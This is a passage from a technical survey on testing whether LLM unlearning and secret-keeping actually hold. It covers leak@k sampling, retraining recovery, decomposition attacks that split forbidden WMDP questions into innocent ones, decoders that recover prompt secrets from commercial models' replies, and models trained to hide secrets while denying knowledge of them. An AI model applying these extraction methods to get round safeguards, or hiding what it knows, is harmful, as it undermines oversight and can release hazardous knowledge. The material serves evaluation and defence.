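| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model, which never saw the facts, still gets 62.2% of them within 128 answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget, but NPO scores 12 points above this baseline, about half of the original model's excess, and BLUR-NPO scores below it. A score far below the baseline, like that of RULE-GradDiff, may not mean the facts are gone, because a model may retain a fact but rank it last among possible answers.

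The same issue arises with MUSE-News, a benchmark for removing news articles. NPO's average score reached 0.94 within 128 answers, close to the original model's 0.97. One question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, Poland. The answer is 669. A retrained model that had not seen the article also produced 669 in one of 64 samples, presumably because it is a natural guess.

On WMDP, they tested NPO and RMU, the latter of which disrupts a model's internal activations on the material to be forgotten. After RMU, multiple-choice leakage rose with the number of attempts, but this is weak evidence because a model that picks options at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Their free-answer test is more convincing. Leakage also rose there under highly random sampling, but there was almost none under nearly deterministic sampling. After NPO, multiple-choice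 leakage stayed at 26% however many answers they drew, but the model was so badly damaged that its free answers were gibberish. When they added a fifth option for not knowing, the model picked it more than 90% of the time.

Any report of leak@k should state the sampling settings, because they affect the measured leakage. Top-p had the largest effect. It limits each choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more attempts, even at a high temperature. A service that fixes p at a low value would therefore look safe in this test, but an attacker with the model's weights could choose any setting.

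### Bounding the chance that the next answer leaks

A tester who has seen no leak in many samples may still want an upper limit on the probability of one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses the upper end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for this. When none of n answers leaks, this limit is about 3/n, the same as before.

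For graded scores, the upper bound on the chance that an answer reveals more than a chosen share of the information is the share of samples above that level plus a margin. The margin uses the same formula as for a guess-number curve, and is 3.8 percentage points with 1,024 samples and 95% confidence. At these settings the bound cannot fall below 3.8%, even if every sample is clean, so a yes-or-no score is better for rare leaks.

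One study applied the yes-or-no bound to a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the developers had succeeded, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. A low upper bound is reassuring, but proving that a particular question leaks requires a lower bound.

Scholten and colleagues also propose training the model to give less varied answers to questions about the deleted material. This can keep the fact from ever appearing in sampled answers, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer might still rank the right one second. In the TOFU test by Reisizadeh and colleagues, adding this training to NPO did not help, with 76.4% leaked within 128 answers, compared with 74.5% without it.

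### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A fact that never appears in the output may be gone from the weights or merely hard to reach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The weights still carry information about that date if they would be predictably different had the organization been founded in 1949 and the developer trained the model and then deleted the date. Removal is complete when the mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights is zero.

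Nobody can compute that for a real model, so they test it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They used the years of twentieth-century events, for example.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, because the training set contains no information about them. If the model can answer questions about them only after retraining, the answers must already have been in the weights, and retraining only made them accessible again. Simpler tests that retrain a model on the deleted facts can't tell whether the model recovered those facts or learned them again.

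For facts learned in the models' original training, every unlearning method tested left most of the information in place. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates how much the attacker recovered, because it includes answers guessed correctly by chance. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 53%, which is about 80% of the original's advantage over chance.

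As a control, they used random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen the test facts reached at most 31.2% accuracy on them after retraining on the others. Chance is 25%, and luck could account for most of the gap because 31.2% was the best result they could obtain on a small test set. When they taught a model the birth years by fine-tuning and then deleted them, two of the three unlearning methods resisted recovery. Tests that teach models facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes facts learned in the original training.

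Deeb and Roger also built a harder case, a model trained to hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Failing to recover facts still doesn't prove that they are gone. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts if the model hides each one by a separate mechanism. The test also can't assess a skill such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

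### Measuring residual information in bits

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, look for leftovers in a model's internal states without trying to extract a fact. They ask how well those states reveal whether a text belonged to the deleted data, a yes-or-no question worth at most one bit. They then divide the information in the original model's states into two parts:

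information in the original model = unlearned part + residual part

The unlearned part is present only in the original model, while the residual part remains after unlearning. The residual part is estimated by training a simple classifier on each model's states and requiring the two classifiers to give the same predictions.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent (which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text) left a residual score of 0.41 bits. RMU left 0.08 bits, and a model retrained without the data had 0.002. The residual score correlated more strongly with the success of two known attacks (0.45 to 0.71) than a membership inference score did (0.24 to 0.51).

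These figures are imprecise. The two parts should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because the original model is the same each time, but they add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU. The residual figure is also a lower bound, so it can show that unlearning failed but not that it worked. RMU, for example, had the lowest residual score in all three model families, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. They had already noted that classifiers trained on the internal states of RMU models do poorly, even though people can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts.

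The audit is also a form of membership inference, so even a high residual score doesn't show that an attacker could recover a particular fact.

### A near-perfect forgetting score alongside recovered answers

Gupta and colleagues show that a standard score and an attack can disagree widely. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then removed what it had learned about two authors, covered by 40 questions. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the deleted questions with that of a model that never saw them.

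A second model then wrote prompts to draw out the answers and revised those that failed. According to an automated judge, 74.7% of the attacks on the SimNPO model succeeded, compared with 87.5% on a model with no unlearning. The rates for the other three methods ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, with RMU the highest.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Forget Quality relies on a statistical comparison, which can easily miss a difference with only 40 questions. The attack figure may be too high, because the judge counted any answer scoring above 0.2 out of 1 as a leak, and its verdict matched a human's in only seven of ten cases. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery from SimNPO with the birthplace of Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from his name. To separate leakage from guessing, a tester would run the same attacks on a model that never saw the two authors. Without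 that comparison, the 74.7% shows that Forget Quality doesn't predict what an attacker can obtain, but it doesn't show how much of what the attacker obtained came from the deleted data.

### Hazardous knowledge and models that never learned it

A tester can easily make a control for TOFU by retraining a small model without the benchmark's invented authors. This is harder for hazardous knowledge, which is spread through ordinary scientific text, and even the baseline for WMDP is uncertain. WMDP comes with collections of documents that are meant to contain the hazardous knowledge, and developers often apply unlearning to those. *SHRED* (2026) searched these documents for keywords from the correct answers and found a match for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of those matches were coincidental. A model could therefore forget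 every document and still answer many of the questions.

Some of the questions aren't hazardous at all. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions judged 20 to be harmless. If a model guesses on the dangerous ones and keeps its original accuracy of 58% on the rest, it scores

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = 0.30

A model that gets all the harmless questions right scores 37%, so a score of 28% would suggest that unlearning had also removed some harmless knowledge.

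O'Brien and colleagues provide the control that is usually missing by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all their data and others after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the fill-in-the-blank questions, with no apparent damage to their general knowledge.

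Further training showed a clear difference between absent and hidden knowledge. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous topics. Its protection rapidly failed after some fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches nothing about biological threats, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. A higher score in that test could have come from new learning as well as recovery, so the Wikipedia result is better evidence of what was in the weights beforehand.

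But a model that hasn't stored a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A test of what is in the weights therefore doesn't measure what a model can do when it can search the web.

### Harmless answers that reveal a fact together

An attacker can also collect a fact in pieces. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had one model break a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, put those to a second model, and combine the answers. They measured what the attacker gained by comparing its confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, p, with its confidence afterwards, q:

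leakage = q × log(q / p)

Multiplying by q gives more weight to gains that leave the attacker confident. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases.

The experiment used WMDP questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. An attacking model broke these into smaller, innocent-looking questions and put them to a second model. For biology, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, the average leakage was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard method of getting round a model's refusals. The smaller questions also set off the safety filter less often. For chemistry, the advantage with this attacker was too small to rule out chance. Some of the gain may not be leakage, since working through smaller questions could help the attacker even if it had to answer them alone. Giving it the same questions without the second model would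 show how much of the gain comes from this.

Testing answers one at a time can miss this kind of leak completely. Suppose one answer contains a random four-digit number, and another contains the sum of that number and a secret code, with any fifth digit dropped. Either answer alone reveals nothing about the code, but subtracting the first from the second gives it. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each of k answers leaks at most ε, the total leak is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. In the example, ε is zero, so the whole leak comes from the second term.

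They also analyse a defence that withholds answers at random. It reduces the model's usefulness in proportion to the share of answers withheld, including for innocent users, who ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### Whether a small gain in guessing is a small gain in danger

A score of 28% on four-option questions may seem almost harmless, because it is 1.12 times the 25% expected from random guessing, a gain of 0.16 bits on the first guess. The model adds even less if the attacker could find the same facts in a library. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which an attacker could use without any model. They also note that WMDP measures factual knowledge related to biological risk and doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm.

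One objection is that the average may hide a few facts that the model knows completely, and one of those might be the only thing an attacker lacks. Another is that a wrong guess takes much more time in some cases than in others. A leak that reduces eight candidates to four saves two tries on average, which is about ten seconds on a keypad but two months if each try is a month-long experiment.

The strongest reason to be careful is that some tasks need many facts at once. Suppose a task needs 20 independent facts, and a single error ruins it. Raising the accuracy on each from 25% to 28% makes success almost ten times as likely, but the chance is still only about one in 100 billion. Raising it from 90% to 93% roughly doubles the chance, from 12% to 23%. A three-point gain that is negligible near chance is therefore serious when accuracy is already high. A tester should report the accuracy itself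 along with the gain, preferably from free answers to all the facts that one task requires.

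## Detecting secrets a model avoids stating

The methods described so far sort candidates from most to least probable, on the assumption that a leak moves the true secret up the list, but training can also move it down. A developer who penalises a model for writing customers' codes may teach it to score those codes below codes it has never seen, and ranking by score would then not reveal the leak.

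### Reading the list backwards

Suppose training has pushed every customer's code into the bottom 1% of the 10,000 candidates, somewhere from 9,901st to 10,000th place. Even the highest-ranked of these codes has an exposure of only

log2 10,000 − log2 9,901 = 0.014 bits

A tester who looks only for high exposure would miss this leak, because the code's exposure is below the 1-bit median for unleaked codes. A guesser who starts at the bottom of the list needs at most 100 guesses and averages 50.5, compared with an average of 5,000.5 for a blind guesser.

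A secret that a model avoids stating has exposure that is too low, which a two-sided test can detect. With 64 codes and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on each side, the tester reports a leak if the mean exposure is above 1.82 bits or below 1.11 bits.

Mean exposure is a poor measure of avoidance, though, because it squeezes the whole bottom half of the list into the range from 0 to 1 bit. If training pushed only one code in ten to the bottom, the mean would fall from 1.44 to 1.30 bits, which 64 codes can't reliably detect. It is better to measure from whichever end of the list is nearer. An attacker who doesn't know which way the leak goes can guess alternately from the top and the bottom, and finds a code of rank r within

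2 × min(r, 10,001 − r) guesses

The tester can calculate exposure from this number instead of the rank. Unleaked codes still have a median exposure of about 1 bit and a mean of about 1.44 bits. A code ranked 9,950th has an exposure of 6.6 bits instead of 0.007. A code near the top loses one bit, because half the guesses come from the bottom of the ranking.

A leak could also place secrets in the middle of the list. To detect this, the tester can plant canaries and use half of them to train a decoder, a program that learns how known secrets show up in a model's behaviour. A simple decoder divides the list into 100 bands of 100 places, counts the known secrets in each band, and guesses from the fullest band first. If 30% of secrets rank between 4,001st and 4,100th, the decoder recovers them within 100 guesses, although both ends of the list look normal. The tester has to measure success on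 the other half of the canaries, because chance alone can make some bands fuller than others.

A decoder can guess the secret without using scores. It learns how probable each reply is under each possible secret, multiplies those probabilities over all the observed replies, and picks the secret with the highest product.

### How a missing number gives itself away

Suppose a model protects a two-digit number by never writing it, and chooses evenly among the other 99. An attacker asks ten times for 20 random two-digit numbers. About 13 of those 99 will be missing from the 200 results by chance, and the secret will be missing too, so the attacker has narrowed 100 candidates to about 14.

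With a four-digit code, 98% of the other codes would also be missing from the replies. The code can leak from so few replies only if the model also avoids similar numbers, for example by writing fewer numbers that start with 7.

Fairoze and colleagues measured this kind of leak in eight commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They put a random number in each model's prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of random numbers or a recipe. They used 1,000 secrets for each model and secret length, and collected ten replies to each request. Their main decoders were small language models fine-tuned to predict the secret's digits from the text of the replies. They tested these decoders on the 10% of secrets held out from training. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret.

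With one-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered every secret from six of the eight models. With two digits, it recovered every secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by chance. Reaching 82% required follow-up questions, such as asking for random numbers beginning with 73 once the decoder had predicted that the code began with 73. Without these questions, recovery from Opus was 44%. With eight digits, the best result was from Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the decoder recovered 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

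GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked far less. With two-digit secrets, their decoders were left with 6.62 and 6.52 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 6.64, and Fairoze and colleagues report no leakage from either model at four digits or more. But they also report that the decoder got the first digit of eight-digit secrets right more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano. Averaging over all eight digits could hide this leakage from Grok 4.1 Fast, because a decoder that gets the first digit right 30% of the time and the other seven at the chance rate of 10% averages only 12.5%.

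### Digits, whole codes and bits

Per-digit accuracy, exact recovery and remaining bits can give very different impressions of the same leak. In each of these invented cases, a decoder gets 55% of the digits of four-digit codes right:

| What the decoder gets right | Digits right | Whole code right | Bits left, of 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two digits always, the others by chance | 55% | 1% | 6.6 |
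| Each digit 55% of the time, independently | 55% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Half the codes completely, with a signal of which half | 55% | 50% | 6.6 |

The third column matters to an attacker with one try per code. An attacker with 100 guesses, however, always finds the code in the first row but recovers only about half of the codes in the last row.

Remaining bits also depend on the decoder's confidence, because Fairoze and colleagues calculate them from the probability the decoder gives each true digit. For Grok 4 with two-digit secrets, the best decoder got 94.5% of digits right, yet the lowest remaining uncertainty was 5.21 bits. That corresponds to a probability of only about 16% for each true digit, which is enough to rank it first if every other digit gets less. The two figures may also come from different decoders, because each is the best for its own metric. A blind guesser starts with 6.64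 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number, and a decoder that is confidently wrong can leave more than that. One decoder for GPT-5.4 nano left more than 10 bits.

### Why the best case needs a second test

For these results, Fairoze and colleagues tried 18 requests and several decoders, then reported the most successful combination of request, number of replies and decoder for each model and secret length. If they chose it by its score on the held-out secrets, luck inflates that score. With 100 held-out secrets, the best of 100 unrelated decoders that had learned nothing would typically get about 18% of first digits right. Luck can't explain a recovery rate of 82%, but it could explain the best first-digit result for GPT-5.4 nano with eight-digit secrets, which was 19% and so is poor evidence of a leak.

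The two-digit test was also easy in another way, because every number in the held-out set had appeared in training. An attacker can arrange this when there are only 100 possible values. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues fixed one decoder per model and tested it on ten held-out numbers:

| Model, two-digit secrets | Digits right, best case | Bits left of 6.64, best case | Digits right, fixed decoder |
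|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 | 11% |

Sonnet's leakage drops from almost complete to roughly chance. For four-digit secrets, a test on about 1,000 new values recovered 1.4% from Opus and 2.3% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts in that test also contained other numbers, so selection is not the only difference from the best case. Those rates are 140 and 230 times chance, so the secrets do leak, but far less than the best case suggests.

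The tester should choose the request and decoder on a separate set of secrets, as with the threshold of a membership test. It also helps to train the same decoder on shuffled labels, as Fairoze and colleagues did, to check that it then does no better than chance. For the leakiest models, 200 to 400 two-digit secrets were enough to train the decoder.

### More avoidance, more leakage

Fairoze and colleagues measured avoidance as

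1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often chance would produce it)

A model that never writes the secret gets an avoidance score of 1, and one that ignores the secret gets 0. Ranking the eight models by avoidance gave almost the same order as ranking them by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the models that leaked and those that barely did. Among the models that leaked, GPT-5.4 avoided its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

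Two other experiments are more convincing. In one, the prompt contained several numbers and an instruction to protect one of them, and the decoder recovered only the protected number above chance. In the other, the researchers changed the wording of the instruction, and a longer, stricter policy made the secret easier to recover. For Opus, the fixed decoder got 5% of digits right after a one-line request to keep the number private and 64% after a formal data-protection policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

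A model can reveal a secret number by avoiding it, but also through the overall meaning of its replies. In a test with one-digit secrets and real users' requests, counting the digits in Opus's replies identified the secret 16% of the time. A decoder that compared the replies' overall meaning, after the researchers deleted every digit, identified it 61% of the time.

Personal facts leak less clearly. A classifier trained on Opus's replies flagged 64% of the memories that were in the prompt, but also about 32% of those that weren't. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, it flagged 14% of the memories in the prompt, compared with 8% for a model that only looked for the memory in the text. Fairoze and colleagues showed that an attacker who can plant instructions can make an assistant encode a protected number through the form of its replies.

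### Stories written around a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found a similar effect with words. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the secret word. The same model, without the secret, then read two stories and tried to pick the one it had written when given a particular word, so chance was 50%. In a harder test, it read one story and had 20 guesses at the word.

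| Model | Right story, writer told not to hint | Right story, writer told to avoid all associations | Word named within 20 guesses, writer told not to hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
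| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The third column shows the same pattern in stories as a code at the bottom of the list. Told to avoid anything associated with "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing furniture and speeding down a highway. The reader looked for a story about patience and picked the other one. Someone who always reversed GPT-5.4's choice would be right 91% of the time. Telling the reader to look for suspicious absences worked less well. It raised accuracy to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok 4, but left Llama, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 below 50%.

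Picking the word that the story resembles less helps only when there are two options. With 20 unrestricted guesses, readers named the secret word in 45 of 210 trials when the writer had been careful not to hint at it, and in 2 of 210 when the writer had avoided all associations with it. Knowing that a story is unlike the secret word still leaves most words as candidates.

Results only slightly below 50% are less certain than they look, because each percentage comes from about 420 comparisons that reuse the same 15 stories. GPT-5.4's accuracy in the "told not to hint" test ranged from 0% for "bracket" to 100% for "entropy", so its average of 41.9% could easily be due to chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the 8.8%.

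When told to avoid all associations, Sonnet wrote about a lighthouse in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, whatever the other secrets were. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader would have to know that Sonnet usually wrote about lighthouses to find the hospital story suspicious.

Measured leakage rose with model size. Accuracy was near chance for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but reached 84% for one with 70 billion. For Gemma 3, it rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But if each model read its own stories, as in the main test, the small models may have scored lower because they were worse at spotting the leaks. The reader does affect the score, since Opus identified the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time and DeepSeek itself only 78%.

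The task matters too. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because the models told the same few jokes regardless of the secret.

### What carries over to secrets in the weights

Both studies concern secrets in the prompt, so their success rates don't apply to secrets learned in training. A secret in the prompt is in the model's context whenever it generates text, along with an instruction to protect it. Fairoze and colleagues note that a general instruction to be discreet, which doesn't say what to protect, gives the decoder no signal to use. A code that appeared in a few training emails normally has no instruction to protect it.

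A model is most likely to avoid stating a secret held in its weights when a developer has trained it against particular content, as some unlearning methods do. The two-sided test works in this case without changes. A decoder takes more work to build than it does for secrets in a prompt, because an attacker can put a thousand different secrets into a prompt but has to train a model to put them into its weights. A tester who plants canaries has already done this training. The canaries need to go through the same suppression training as the real secrets, or the decoder will learn the wrong pattern.

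### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One set gives hints about a word without ever saying it, and another answers as if the user were a woman, or a man. Both hold the secret in their weights. A third model obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt and has learned not to decode it for the user. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from the replies to direct questions, with various kinds of help:

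| What the auditor had | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Also likely next words, read from a middle layer | 4.1% | 21.4% | 66.2% |
| Also descriptions of active internal features | 1.4% | 26.3% | 87.0% |
| Also the end of an answer that began "My secret is:" or similar | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| Also a continuation written as if by the user | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

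The auditor had one guess each for the word and the gender, and five for the instruction, where the figure is how closely the best guess matched. Getting the model to finish a sentence nearly always revealed the gender and the instruction, but hardly ever the word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that training had strongly suppressed that English word, and that asking for it in another language worked better. A tester who ranked English words by the model's score could therefore miss the word.

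The prompt affected the auditor's success even more than the tools did. When the auditor saw hints instead of refusals, it named the secret word 42% of the time from the reply alone and 85% of the time when it also had words drawn from the model's internal states.

Later work trained models to read another model's internal states and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that these readers named the secret word 21% of the time after direct questions, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. But such readers can do much worse than asking the model directly. When Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, the open models answered over 80% of direct questions, but the readers recovered only about 14% of the facts from their internal states.

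The result also depends on what the guesser already knows. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested readers on secrets drawn from 20 possible words. When the readers wrote their answers freely, they were right in 17% to 65% of samples. Scoring the 20 words directly raised accuracy for every reader and more than doubled it for one. In the free answers, general words such as "secret" had taken probability away from the true word.

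Training a reader on a model that hides a secret can make the reader worse at detecting that secret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained readers on the internal states of models that were hiding a word. They expected each reader to specialize in its model's secret, but in the clearest case, readers trained on a model with the same secret named the word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on models with other secrets and 94% for a reader trained on an ordinary model. A simple classifier could still find the word inside a reader trained on the same secret. That secret was present throughout the reader's training, so the reader may have learned to ignore it. A reader meant for measuring leakage should be trained on many different secrets, with the right answer given for each.

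Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which made methods that read internal states look unrealistically good at finding the word. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied facts that the models' own developers had trained them to suppress. They asked Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

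Some of the same methods worked, and among the most effective was dropping the usual chat format and letting the model continue a plain text. The strongest methods also worked on larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but none of the methods eliminated false answers. The researchers had favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so these results are weaker evidence about facts that a model never states.

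### Every guess number assumes an attacker

The secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues leaked 1% or 85% of the time, depending on the questions and tools. Neither figure is the true leakage. If one attacker needs 100 guesses on average to find a secret, the best possible attacker needs no more than that, so a successful attack sets a lower limit on the leakage. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit, because another prompt, a better decoder or the same list of guesses in reverse order might succeed. GPT-5.4 nano looked almost safe with two-digit secrets, but in the test with real users' requests, a decoder that used only the length of its replies, with the digits removed, identified a one-digit secret 26% of the time, against 10% by chance. An upper limit has to come from an argument that covers every attacker, such as a differential privacy proof.
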